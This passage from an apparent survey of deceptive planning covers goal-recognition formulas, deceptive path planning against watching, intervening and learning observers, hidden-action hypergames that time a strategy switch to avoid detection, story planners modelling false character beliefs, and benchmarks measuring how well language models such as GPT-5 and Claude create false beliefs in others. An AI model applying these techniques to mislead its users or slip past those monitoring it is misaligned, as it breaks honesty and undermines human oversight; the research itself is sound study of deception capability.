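Even if Ann says nothing, Bob can try to infer her goal from her actions. Suppose he watches her leave the study with the letter. She can't give him a false belief about where the letter is, but he doesn't know where she is taking it, and he may guess wrong if she sets off in the wrong direction. Planners for this kind of deception usually model how an observer infers a goal from actions, rather than storing the observer's beliefs as atoms or possible worlds. They then look for actions that would lead the observer to infer the wrong goal.

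### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. Older programs matched the actions against a library of known plans. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner replaced the library with an ordinary planner. They assumed that agents are roughly efficient, so a goal is more likely when the observed actions deviate less from a lowest-cost plan for it. For each candidate goal, the 2010 version compares the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest cost of a plan that does not.

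Many deceptive planners use a simpler formula. If O is the sequence of observed actions, the probability of goal G is

P(G | O) = P(G) e^(−βΔ(G)) / Σ P(H) e^(−βΔ(H)),

where the sum runs over all candidate goals H. P(G) is the probability that the observer gave G beforehand. Δ(G) is the extra cost of reaching G by way of the observed actions, compared with a cheapest plan from the start. The number β expresses how efficient the observer expects the agent to be.

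Suppose the kitchen and the library are each four steps from the study, in opposite directions, and Bob considers them equally likely. Ann takes two steps towards the library. Going on to the library would bring her total to four steps, so Δ(library) = 0. Turning back to the kitchen would take six more steps and bring her total to eight, so Δ(kitchen) = 4. With β = 1, the probability that she is going to the library is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. If Bob expects Ann to wander, so that β is 0.1, the probability is about 0.60.

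*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) derives a similar formula for environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. The observer's prediction depends only on where the agent started and where it is now, because the steps already taken count equally for every goal and cancel out. When the observer expected the agent to behave almost randomly, the planner took a shortest route, since no detour could have misled such an observer.

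### Showing the false and hiding the true

A deceptive planner reverses goal recognition by looking for a plan that reaches the real goal but would lead an observer to infer another goal, or none. In the early 1980s, J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley set out a general theory of deception that distinguished dissimulation, which hides what is true, from simulation, which shows something false. Ann dissimulates if she puts the letter in her pocket, and simulates if she walks towards the library. According to Price and colleagues' summary of the theory, every deception hides something, but a deceiver must also show something false to make an observer believe something false.

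Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardiña applied these ideas to routes in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017). They call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more likely than any other candidate, and deceptive if it does not. A route's last deceptive point is the last place where the real goal is not yet the most likely candidate. Their simplest way of showing the false is to go to a decoy goal first and then to the real one.

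Close to the real goal, no route can deceive such an observer. Masters and Sardiña call the distance at which this begins the radius of maximum probability. It follows from the formula above if the goals are equally likely beforehand and every move costs the same in both directions. Let d(x,y) be the lowest cost of getting from x to y, S the start, R the real goal and D a decoy. At a place x, the real goal is ahead of the decoy if

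d(x,R) − d(S,R) < d(x,D) − d(S,D).

Going from R to D by way of x cannot be cheaper than going directly, so d(x,D) is at least d(R,D) − d(x,R). Whatever route the agent took, the real goal is therefore ahead whenever

d(x,R) < ½ [d(R,D) + d(S,R) − d(S,D)].

With the kitchen and library at opposite ends of the house, the radius is ½(8 + 4 − 4) = 4 steps. Ann's first step towards the kitchen would reveal her goal, so she can deceive Bob only by walking towards the library. If both rooms are instead ten steps from the study, along a corridor that forks one step before the two doors, the radius is ½(2 + 10 − 10) = 1, and Bob can't tell which room she is going to until she takes her last step.

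### Counting deceptive actions

Because distances on a map are little help in problems such as stacking blocks or loading trucks, Price and colleagues defined deceptive actions for any classical planning problem. An action is truthful if it is the first step of some optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, and otherwise it is deceptive. The program recalculates the optimal plans after every action, so a wrong turn followed by the best route from there counts as one deceptive action. The definition does not depend on any particular method of goal recognition.

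Price and colleagues use it to measure whole plans:

- The deceptive quantity is the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of actions in the plan.
- The deception cost is the plan's extra cost over an optimal plan, divided by the plan's total cost.
- The deception score is the deceptive quantity divided by the deception cost. It is 0 if the plan costs no more than an optimal one.

Some methods for making deceptive plans use landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only way into a room is through a locked door, having the key is a landmark for getting into the room. Finding all the landmarks of a problem is as hard as planning, so programs usually find only some of them.

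In one example, a robot on a grid needs four keys to reach its real goal. A decoy goal requires three of the same keys and a different fourth one. An optimal plan costs 24. One method has the robot go to the decoy and then return for the key it still needs. Another has it collect the three shared keys, nearest first, then the remaining key, and then go to the real goal.

| | All the way to the decoy first | Shared keys first |
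|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plan | 48 | 30 |
| Deceptive actions | 14 | 4 |
| Deceptive quantity | 14/48 = 0.29 | 4/30 = 0.13 |
| Deception cost | (48 − 24)/48 = 0.5 | (30 − 24)/30 = 0.2 |
| Deception score | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The plan with only four deceptive actions gets the better score. When every action costs 1, the length of the plan cancels out, and the score is the number of deceptive actions per unit of extra cost, here 14/24 and 4/6. It therefore measures the efficiency of the deception rather than the amount. A deceptive action always adds at least one unit of extra cost, and at most two if the agent can undo it with one further action, so any deceptive plan made of such actions scores between 0.5 and 1. On an open grid, a step in the wrong direction always adds two units, which probably explains why no method averaged more than 0.50 in the navigation tests.

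Price and colleagues tested twelve new methods and the older method of going first to the decoy nearest the real goal. They used three domains: grid navigation with keys, block stacking, and logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. Each domain had ten problems with three candidate goals per problem. They ran two goal recognisers on the plans and recorded for how much of each plan each recogniser did not rank the real goal first. The table gives the averages for logistics with the recogniser that takes landmarks into account.

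| Plan | Cost | Deception score | Real goal not ranked first | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 13.7 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 s |
| Nearest decoy first | 21.3 | 0.72 | 91% | 2.6 s |
| Decoy with the most shared landmarks first | 22.3 | 0.72 | 91% | 1.4 s |
| Shared landmarks first | 17.5 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.6 s |
| In-between state first | 16.0 | 0.85 | 54% | 65.9 s |

The "in-between state" is not very far from either the real goal or the candidate goal nearest the start. This method has the best score in the table because its few deceptive actions add little to the plan's cost, but it misled the recogniser for only 54 per cent of the plan. Collecting shared landmarks first produced plans that cost almost four units more than an optimal plan and misled the recogniser no more often. The recogniser's errors are a better guide than the score for someone who wants to hide a goal, and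 the old method of visiting a decoy caused as many errors as any new method. In the other domains, visiting a decoy raised the recogniser's errors from 31 to 83 per cent in navigation and from 33 to 79 per cent in block stacking, at roughly twice the cost of an optimal plan.

An optimal plan contains no deceptive actions, yet it left the recogniser wrong 40 per cent of the time in logistics. An action can also count as deceptive without suggesting a false goal. If Ann paces up and down in the study, her steps count as deceptive because they don't bring her closer to the kitchen, but they don't suggest the library either.

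### Whether ambiguity is deception

In 2018, Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues proposed hiding the true goal without showing anything false. Their planner makes the same plan whichever candidate goal is real, and departs from it only at the last possible moment. They wanted to protect an agent that doesn't know which method of goal recognition its observer uses. Until the plans diverge, the actions carry no information about the goal, so a better recogniser would not help the observer.

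Price and colleagues deny that such a plan is deceptive. In the forked corridor, Ann's first nine steps fit the kitchen and the library equally well, and Bob correctly believes that she is going to one of the two. By Price and colleagues' definition all ten steps are truthful, whereas Masters and Sardiña would count the first nine as deceptive because the real goal does not yet look more likely than the other. The two groups disagree about whether deception requires a false belief or whether keeping someone ignorant is enough. If it requires a false belief, Price and colleagues are right about an observer who keeps both goals in mind. But if Bob has to pick one door to guard, he will pick the wrong one half the time, and Ann may not care whether he was deceived or just unsure.

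Savas and colleagues treat ambiguity as a type of deception and let the user choose between it and exaggeration, which means moving as though towards a decoy. For exaggeration, each step has the cost

1 + P(real goal) − P(likeliest decoy).

For ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals, with each pair counted twice. If the kitchen is Ann's real goal, the two positions described above have these costs:

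| | Two steps towards the library | In the forked corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the kitchen | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the library | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Cost for exaggeration | 0.04 | 1 |
| Cost for ambiguity | 1.93 | 0 |

A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the behaviour with the lowest total cost among those that give the agent the best chance of reaching its real goal. Another setting lowers the cost of later steps, which encourages longer detours. Savas and colleagues also added a time limit in a simulation of Manhattan traffic. When the agent had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of 0.8, it took a shortest route, but with a 40-minute limit it first crossed town towards the decoy.

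In tests of the exaggerated routes, people saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of a route and guessed where it led. In a study with 320 people and two candidate goals, the planner's route produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route, and twice as many as a method that improves a route by small local changes. Going to the decoy first also produced significantly more wrong guesses than either of those two alternatives. A second study, with 240 people and four goals, showed a weakness in choosing the decoy nearest the real goal. This decoy was on a shortest route to the real goal, so visiting it required no detour, and people guessed the real goal significantly more often than with the planner's route.

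Savas and colleagues left ambiguous routes out of these studies because an earlier experiment by Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa had found them less deceptive than exaggerated ones. That fits the view of Price and colleagues that ambiguity is at best a weak way to create a false belief, though keeping a secret may still take less effort with an ambiguous route.

### Observers who get in the way

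The observers in these studies only watch. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, consider one that can place an obstacle in the agent's way. The observer chooses the obstacle i that it expects to cost the agent most:

i\* = the i that maximises Σ b(G) J(G,i).

Here b(G) is the observer's current belief that the goal is G, and J(G,i) is the cost of reaching G once the obstacle is in place. A false belief is useful to the agent only if it changes this choice.

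Suppose Bob wants to delay Ann and can lock one door as she leaves the study. Locking the kitchen door would add ten steps to a trip to the kitchen, and locking the library door would add six to a trip to the library. If p is the probability he assigns to her going to the kitchen, he expects the kitchen lock to delay her by 10p steps and the library lock by 6(1 − p). He therefore locks the library door if p is below 0.375. At p = 0.5 he locks the kitchen door, and her trip there takes 14 steps. If she first takes one step towards the library, the goal-recognition formula with β = 1 gives p = 0.12, so he locks the library door. She can then turn round and reach the kitchen in six steps altogether. Walking further towards the library would only lengthen her trip.

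Suttle and colleagues built planners that minimise either the harm the observer expects to do, which resembles ambiguity, or the harm it will actually do, which resembles exaggeration. On two grids, they compared these planners with the exaggeration and ambiguity methods of Savas and colleagues, and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle. Deception mattered mainly from step 1 to step 5 on one grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the other. If the observer intervened during these steps, the new planners usually had shorter total routes than the older deceptive methods and did about as well as the cautious planner or better. But on the second grid the older ambiguity method did better than the new planners after step 26, and results outside these ranges were mixed. The older methods also detoured towards decoys that did not affect where the observer would put the obstacle.

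### Observers who learn from earlier encounters

A deception that works once may fail when the observer has seen it before. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent travel across a map 400 times while a neural network, trained beforehand on shortest routes, predicted which of five goals the agent was heading for. The network made each prediction after seeing the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route. It then received the full route and the real goal, and the agent received the network's prediction.

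An existing method that keeps several goals equally likely worked well at first, but its routes hardly varied, and the network soon learned to recognise them. An agent that changed its behaviour after every trip also did worse over time, because each change was based on the observer's behaviour on the previous trip, and the observer had learned more by the next one. Cao and colleagues call this adaptation lag.

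Their own program also adapts after every trip. After every second trip, it also adjusts the behaviour from which the next adaptations start, judging a starting point by how well the agent does after adapting. Over 100 repetitions of the 400 trips, on maps of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares, this program kept the predicted probability of the real goal lower than any other method. Its routes were slightly longer and kept changing. In a further test, a pirate chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the network rated most likely. As the network gained experience, the pirate caught every kind of agent more often, but it caught the agent using this program least often.

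Cao and colleagues give a proof that the adjustment accounts for how the observer will learn. The proof relies on a second-order term, which describes how a change in the agent's route alters what the observer learns from it. Their experiments used an approximation that takes less compute but omits second-order terms, so it is unclear how much of the result the proof explains.

### Several agents with one deception

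A team can divide a deception among its members. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026), each agent plans a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again. The planner gives every short sequence of moves a score C, which is lower the closer the moves bring the agent to its real goal or to a decoy. It picks a sequence at random, with probability proportional to e^(−λC). With a large λ the agent nearly always follows the lowest-scoring sequence, and lowering λ makes it less predictable. The weight on the decoy can change along the way, so an agent can head for the decoy early and turn towards its real goal later.

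In one simulation, two agents shared a budget of 1,500 steps, of which they could spend 450 on detours. When their steps cost the same, both made similar detours. When one agent's steps cost four times as much, the other did more of the deceiving. Another simulation imitates a volleyball attack, in which three of four runners should threaten the wrong side of the net. Any other split adds a penalty of

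12(n − 3)² + 12(m − 1)²,

where n runners are on the false side and m on the true side. No runner has a fixed role, so the one who stays on the true side can differ from one attack to the next.

This kind of coordination takes a lot of computation. With four possible moves and three steps of lookahead, one agent has 4³ = 64 sequences to consider, but four agents whose moves must be evaluated together have 4¹² combinations, or about 16.8 million. Fang and colleagues suggest examining only the most promising combinations. They show that the agents move as intended, but they did not test whether the movements would mislead a person or a goal recogniser. Their observer also does not interfere or learn.

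### Hidden abilities

An observer who knows the agent's goal may still be wrong about what the agent can do. For example, Bob might not know that Ann has a key to the kitchen, so he expects her to go round through the garden and waits for her there.

*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a defender who hides its presence from an attacker. For example, a thief in a showroom believes that the automatic doors open at random, but the defender controls them and tries to lead the thief into a trap. The planner predicts the thief's choices by assuming that better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. It also limits the number of steps in which the defender may interfere. A defender who keeps opening the same door will make the thief suspicious, because if a room has three doors that are equally likely to open, the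 chance that the first five openings are all of the same door is only 1 in 81.

When both sides knowingly act against each other, researchers can model the conflict as a hypergame, in which the players may have different models of the game. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study a hypergame in which the target's model lacks some of the deceiver's actions. The deceiver knows both the true game and the target's version. A hidden action is most useful while the target still plans without it, so the deceiver has to decide when to reveal it.

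The deceiver begins by playing as the target expects, following a Nash equilibrium of the target's version of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. At some point the deceiver switches to an equilibrium strategy for the true game. The switch can come well before the hidden action. In one example, the target believes a cell is a wall, but the deceiver can pass through it. The deceiver heads for that cell from the start, so it departs from what the target expects before it reaches the cell.

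The planner predicts when the target will notice the switch in strategy by assuming that the target uses a standard statistical test. After each move, the target calculates how probable its observation was under the new strategy, divides that by how probable it was under the old one, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the target notices the switch when the total passes a threshold, which Shi and colleagues set at 2. If each move is twice as likely under the new strategy, each adds about 0.69, and the target notices after three moves.

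The deceiver cannot know how the target will act between noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is. Shi and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the target plays the true game perfectly from the moment it notices. They also assume that the target knows in advance what the new strategy would look like, although a real target would not. They calculate the benefit as the deceiver's expected payoff with the switch, minus its payoff if the target had known about the hidden action all along. Both assumptions favour the target, so the result is a lower bound.

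The planner was tested on a simplified game of soccer on a grid of three rows and five columns. Both players move one cell at a time, but the deceiver can also jump two cells down. In one position, the target has the ball and believes that moving left is certain to win. The deceiver jumps into the cell the target is entering, which gives each player an even chance of getting the ball. The target would not have moved left if it had known about the jump.

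Hiding the jump added between 0 and 72.3 points on a scale of 100, depending on the starting position, and generally added more when the target began with the ball. Shi and colleagues read the maximum as a gain of about 70 percentage points in the chance of winning, but their planner also counts a loss as −100, so part of the gain may come from avoiding losses. The target's slowness to notice accounted for up to 46.6 points. Misjudging the detection threshold had little effect. When the planner assumed a threshold of 2 and the true one was anywhere from 1 to 12, the score fell by at most 3.5 points in the cases tested. Shi and colleagues did not test a deceiver who is wrong about which actions the target knows, a mistake that could let the target anticipate the hidden move.

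## Story planners whose characters act on false beliefs

Stories need characters who are mistaken, who lie and whose plans fail. Ordinary planners guarantee that every action in a plan will work, so they leave out such errors, lies and failures. Thorne and Young (2017), in *Generating Stories that Include Failed Actions by Modeling False Character Beliefs*, point out that this guarantee suits a factory robot but not "characters bumbling through a story world". A program could simulate each character as a separate agent, but the story might then never reach the ending its author wants. Story planners instead control all the characters centrally. The planner has complete information about the story world, but must make each character act only on what that character has seen and heard.

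### Giving every character a reason

In 2010, Mark Riedl and R. Michael Young presented a planner with two requirements that later story planners kept: the story has to reach the author's goal, and every action has to serve a goal of the character who performs it. This is known as intentional planning. Suppose an author wants a scene in which Bob searches the study while the letter is in the kitchen. An ordinary planner would send him to the study without a reason, but an intentional planner has to give him one, such as wanting the letter.

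Riedl and Young's planner required every character's plan to succeed. Stephen Ware and others later relaxed this, so that a character only needed a plan that could work, even if something prevented it. But these planners still treated the characters as omniscient. Bob would know the letter was in the kitchen and have no reason to look in the study, so the planner would find no story.

### Separate facts for each character

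*Incorporating Global and Local Knowledge in Intentional Narrative Planning* (Teutenberg and Porteous, 2015) represents each character's beliefs as a separate set of facts. With n characters, a state has n + 2 sets: one for each character, one for the true facts, and one for "popular belief", which is what an otherwise uninformed person would know. When one character predicts what another will do, it assumes the other acts on popular belief. This avoids nested beliefs, but it means that if Ann tells Bob something in private, she cannot take it into account when predicting what he will do.

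Characters perceive the actions they take part in and whatever is at a place they enter, but perceive nothing while unconscious. To make a deceptive action, the designer gives it a misleading effect that others can perceive and a flag that they cannot. Juliet's feigned death works this way:

| Action | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| feign-death | Juliet has the drug, and it is a potion | feigning-death(Juliet) | alive(Juliet), conscious(Juliet), has(Juliet,drug) |
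| awaken | feigning-death(Juliet) | alive(Juliet), conscious(Juliet) | feigning-death(Juliet) |

Even the true state lists Juliet as not alive, and only the flag distinguishes this from real death. She feigns death so that her guardian, Capulet, will grieve and lose his power to stop her marrying Romeo. But Romeo comes to the chapel, perceives that she is not alive, and kills himself, which Juliet does not notice because she is unconscious. When she wakes and finds that she can no longer marry him, she buys poison and dies too. Juliet meant to deceive Capulet, but the planner uses her trick on Romeo because the author's goal is for both lovers to die.

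This story has 17 actions. When Teutenberg and Porteous asked for the shortest story with the same ending, their planner found one with 11 actions. A greedy search, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment, found one with 20.

Their planner includes an action only if its preconditions are true both in the world and in the character's beliefs. Bob could therefore go to the study to get the letter, but he could never try to take it and fail.

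### A trick in *Treasure Island*

Shirvani, Ware and Farrell (2017), in *A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning*, replaced popular belief with beliefs nested to any depth. Their model resembles a Kripke model in which each character has exactly one arrow from every state, leading to the state the character believes is actual. A character can therefore be wrong but never unsure. When an action occurs, the planner also applies it to the believed state of everyone who observes it, while the others keep their old beliefs. A character who sees an action it thought impossible first accepts that the action's preconditions must have been true, then accepts its effects.

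The example is a simplified *Treasure Island*. Jim Hawkins and the pirate Long John Silver start in port. Hawkins has a treasure map but needs Silver to take him to the island, and Silver thinks there is no treasure. Each wants the treasure for himself, and the author wants Hawkins to get it.

| Action | Requires | Effect | Who needs a reason | Who observes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rumour | The treasure is buried on the island | Silver believes that it is | Hawkins | Hawkins |
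| sail | Both are in port | Both are on the island | Silver | Both |
| dig | Hawkins is on the island, and the treasure is buried | The treasure is above ground | Hawkins | Both |
| take | The taker is on the island, and the treasure is above ground | The taker has the treasure | The taker | Both |

The story has four steps:

1. Hawkins spreads the rumour. Silver now believes in the treasure, and Hawkins knows that he does.
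2. Silver sails with Hawkins to the island. He plans to let Hawkins dig up the treasure and then take it. He can count on Hawkins to dig because he knows that Hawkins wants it too.
3. Hawkins digs up the treasure.
4. Hawkins takes it before Silver does.

Without the rumour, Silver would believe that digging up the treasure was impossible. He could not include that action in a plan, so he would have no reason to sail.

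The rumour is true, so Hawkins manipulates Silver without lying to him. The precondition for spreading the rumour rules out a lie, much like Cohen and Perrault's precondition for informing someone.

### Characters who try the impossible

Thorne and Young's planner, HeadSpace, lets characters attempt actions that cannot succeed. Each action has material preconditions, which must be true in the world for it to work, and epistemic preconditions, which the character must believe to try it. Sanghrajka, Young and Thorne developed the planner further in *HeadSpace* (2022). If a character attempts an action whose material preconditions are false, nothing in the world changes. The character notices the failure and becomes unsure of every belief that had made the action seem possible.

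In *Evaluating Reader Comprehension of Plan-Based Stories Containing Failed Actions* (2022), Sanghrajka and Young describe a prisoner, Dolores, who can reach a gun from her cell and wrongly believes it is loaded. She picks it up and tries to shoot the lock off the door, but nothing happens, so she is no longer sure that the gun is loaded. She checks, finds it empty, picks up some bullets, loads it, shoots the lock off and escapes.

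HeadSpace has no nested beliefs, so Dolores could not plan around what a guard thinks she believes. In the 2022 version, an action changes only the beliefs of the character who performs it. Bob would still believe the letter was in the study even if he watched Ann take it away.

### How Sabre computes beliefs and checks reasons

Ware and Siler's *Sabre* (2021) combines intentions with beliefs nested to any depth. The author and each character have their own utility functions, which give every state a score. For example, an honest merchant's function gives one point per coin, but zero if she has committed a crime.

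The designer states when each character observes an action, and Sabre works out the resulting beliefs with a rule much like Muise and colleagues' witnessing rule. If action a has the effect g under condition p, then for every character c it also has the effect

(c observes a, and c believes p) → c believes g.

Applying the rule to its own results gives nested beliefs. For example, if Ann carries the letter away while believing that Bob is in the study, she then believes that he believes the letter is in the kitchen. The nesting could go on forever, but the problem's conditions and utility functions include only finitely many beliefs, so Sabre computes only the effects that could affect those conditions and functions.

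A witness can also misinterpret what it sees. In Ware and Siler's example, an attack kills the victim only if the attacker is armed. So if a guard sees a bandit kill Tom but wrongly believes the bandit is unarmed, the guard will keep believing Tom is alive unless the guard learns of the death in some other way.

Suppose that Ann has sent Bob out and moved the letter, and that the author now wants Bob back in the study. Sabre can send him there only if it finds a plan for him that meets these conditions:

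- It begins with his return to the study.
- He could carry it out if the world were as he believes it to be.
- In that world, it would raise his utility.
- He would expect every other character in the plan to have a reason to play their part.
- It contains no unnecessary actions, so leaving out any one or more of them would give a worse result or break another of these conditions.

Returning and taking the letter meets all five, because Bob believes that the letter is still in the study. Sabre finds this plan by running its search again from the state Bob believes to be real. If his plan depended on Ann, Sabre would run another search from the state he thinks she believes to be real. The paper's written definition correctly measures a character's improvement from before the action, but its pseudocode measures it from just after, which would wrongly reject an action that satisfies the character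 immediately.

Once Bob is in the study, Sabre cannot have him try to take the missing letter, because its plans include only actions that are possible in the real state. It also cannot make him unsure where the letter is. When he sees the letter is gone, he has to believe it is in some other particular place. Ware and Siler accept this limit for the sake of speed. Ostari, a story planner that does represent uncertainty, ran out of memory when they tried it on one small problem. They concede that murder mysteries may need uncertainty.

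### Running times

In the 2021 tests, Sabre solved a small pirate problem in a millisecond, but two problems from a game about fetching medicine for a grandmother took an average of 6.2 hours. Ware and Siler also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. On the pirate problem, the full model allowed two stories of the shortest possible length. Making the characters omniscient left none, while keeping their beliefs but removing their intentions gave four, including two that the full model rejected.

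In *An Answer Set Encoding for Narrative Planning with Theory of Mind*, Siler and Ware (2025) tested whether a general-purpose logic solver could do as well as Sabre. They rewrote the model as about 115 logical rules and ran both on the same computer.

| Problem | Sabre, default settings | Sabre, best settings | Logic solver, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | 122 s |
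| Jailbreak | 20.3 s | 0.2 s | 15.4 s |
| Basketball | 607 s | 2.2 s | 602 s |
| Deerhunter | 4.2 s | under 0.1 s | 17,894 s |
| Secret agent | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | 48,722 s |

Five other problems were too large for the solver. Its advantage is that researchers can easily change the rules. It can also fill in facts that the author leaves open, though this doesn't always improve the story. When Siler and Ware let it choose the starting positions in *Jailbreak*, it put the main character in front of the police with a smuggled weapon, which allowed the story to end with an arrest after one action.

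### What readers understood and preferred

Shirvani and colleagues tested their 2017 model on three stories they had worked out by hand. In one, thieves mark Alibaba's house so they can find it again, but he moves the mark to the guardhouse, where they are arrested. Readers recruited online answered questions about what the characters believed, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. On the 62 questions where readers agreed on an answer, their nested model matched the readers 95 per cent of the time. A model with popular belief matched them 54 per cent of the time, and one with omniscient characters 40 per cent.

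The researchers chose stories that showed the benefits of nested beliefs, and they excluded readers who failed comprehension questions. Many people confused what a sheriff believed with what a gunman thought the sheriff believed. The study is therefore good evidence about how attentive readers follow such plots, but it doesn't show that most stories need nested beliefs. The researchers think one level or none is probably enough for many stories.

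In *Combining Intentionality and Belief* (Shirvani, Farrell and Ware, 2018), readers compared pairs of plans for a pirate who wanted treasure. They preferred plans that suited both her goals and her beliefs to all other plans (p = 0.011, with 60 answers). Their preference was weaker when the other plan suited only her goals or only her beliefs (p = 0.085).

The evidence for HeadSpace is weaker. Sanghrajka and Young asked 42 people to rate answers to questions about why characters did things, but only 9 passed the comprehension check. On a four-point scale, they gave an average of 3.11 to answers predicted to be good from the plan's structure and 2.11 to those predicted to be poor. The paper reports p = 0.0065, but the t value printed beside it is the cut-off for p = 0.05, so the strength of the result is unclear. The study tested whether readers understood the failed actions but did not test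 whether they enjoyed the stories.

### Controlling both sides of a deception

A story planner has an easier task than a real deceiver. Christian's Deception Planner has to rule out every other plan that its target might choose. A story planner needs only one plan that the target could reasonably follow, and can then make the target follow it. In *Treasure Island*, Silver could take the treasure as soon as Hawkins digs it up, but the planner doesn't choose that action. A real Hawkins would risk Silver taking the treasure before he could.

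The planner can also arrange coincidences. Ware and Siler (2025) give an example with Robin Hood's enemies in *MicroTales*, a set of building blocks for story problems. The sheriff wants to bring Prince John the crown and looks for him in Sherwood Forest, not knowing that John has gone on to the abbey. John then walks back into the forest, although he thinks the sheriff is at the castle. They meet because the planner moves them both.

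The planner loses this control when a person plays one of the characters. In their 2018 paper, Shirvani and colleagues also describe a fishing contest between a human player and a computer-controlled crook. Either could secretly switch the two bags of fish when handing one in. If the crook expected the player to fish honestly, it might catch nothing and then switch the bags. Of the 82 players whose data the researchers kept, 72 said the crook's behaviour made sense. Only 28 won, which required anticipating something the crook would do.

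## Testing language models on planning for another's beliefs

The planners described so far need a formal list of facts, actions and rules about who sees what. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can attempt the same kind of problem from a description in plain English. This calls on theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to understand what others believe and want. Most tests of theory of mind in language models tell a story such as the Sally–Anne test and ask what a character believes. The events have already happened, and the model only has to work out who saw them. Ann's problem is harder because she has to choose the events herself. Since 2025, several studies have given language models problems more like hers.

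### Moving people and objects

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, told language models what the characters in a scene should believe and had the models act to produce those beliefs. One of their examples is similar to the letter example. Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is in the reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception.

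The test, NCP-ExploreToM, extends ExploreToM, a 2024 program that tracks what each character believes and can therefore check automatically whether a plan has worked. The model has six actions. It can bring a person into a room or take one out, move an object to another room, put it in a container or take it out, and change one of its properties, such as a laptop's charge. People see everything that happens in their room but cannot see inside containers, and they move only when the model moves them.

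Each basic goal is a belief about which room an object is in, which room a person is in, which container an object is in or what property an object has. A belief of depth one can be true or false, and in a belief of depth two each level can be true or false, so there are 4 × (2 + 4) = 24 basic goals. Slater and colleagues added 64 pairs and 32 triples of these. They set each of the 120 goals in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which makes 600 tasks. In 440 tasks, at least one of the required beliefs is false.

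Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, so there was one human attempt at every task. They used a drag-and-drop display because people in a pilot study had done badly with a text version like the one the models used. They had passed two simple false-belief tasks before they started, so an unselected group would probably have done worse. Each task also had a question-answering version for the models. The model read a story in which the goal was achieved, answered a question about each part of the goal, and passed if all its answers were right.

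| | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, answering questions | True beliefs, acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 of 440 (80%) | 77% | 88% |
| People | 55% | Not tested | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 (48%) | 81% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 (36%) | 81% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 (34%) | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 (0%) | 10% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 (0%) | 7% | 86% |

The two Haiku models did very well with true beliefs but created the required false beliefs only once in 880 attempts. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model can often create true beliefs just by making the listed facts true while everyone watches. To create a false belief, the model has to choose who leaves and when, so that somebody misses something.

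Slater and colleagues consider it a positive sign that all the models did better with true beliefs, which suggests that models will be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But people showed the same gap, and for GPT-5, the most successful model, it was only 8 percentage points. The gap probably reflects how hard the tasks are, in which case it will offer less protection as models improve.

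Three of the models answered the questions about false beliefs correctly in more than 80 per cent of tasks, but created those beliefs in fewer than half. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It created the false beliefs in 74 (73 per cent) of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, a little below its overall rate, so its answers were a poor predictor of which beliefs it could create. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at problems presented as tasks for an agent.

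Adding goals made the tasks harder. GPT-5 succeeded in 140 of 240 further false-belief tasks that each combined four or five basic goals. Beliefs of depth two were no harder than beliefs of depth one for people and the newer models, whereas each extra level adds considerable computation to solving a compiled problem.

The five settings differ only in the names of people, rooms and objects, which would make no difference to a symbolic planner. Compared with the government building, the models' odds of success were 29 per cent higher in the hotel and 27 per cent lower at the wedding. Slater and colleagues also report that the models' results varied more between settings than people's did. On false-belief tasks, the standard deviation between settings was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2 for people. But with only 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of about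 4 points at GPT-5's success rate, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The characters always go where the model sends them, much as they do for Muise and colleagues' planner, which controls every agent. A real Olivia might refuse to leave or come back early. The goals also come without any motive, so the results show what models can do when told to create a false belief, not when they would choose to create one. The developers have since released stronger models than all six, so GPT-5's 80 per cent shows what a 2025 model could do rather than the present limit.

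### Choosing what to reveal

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested the opposite case, in which a model can talk but cannot act. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as how safe AI systems are, how fast companies develop them and how much the public trusts them. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The persuader may leave facts out but may not state anything false.

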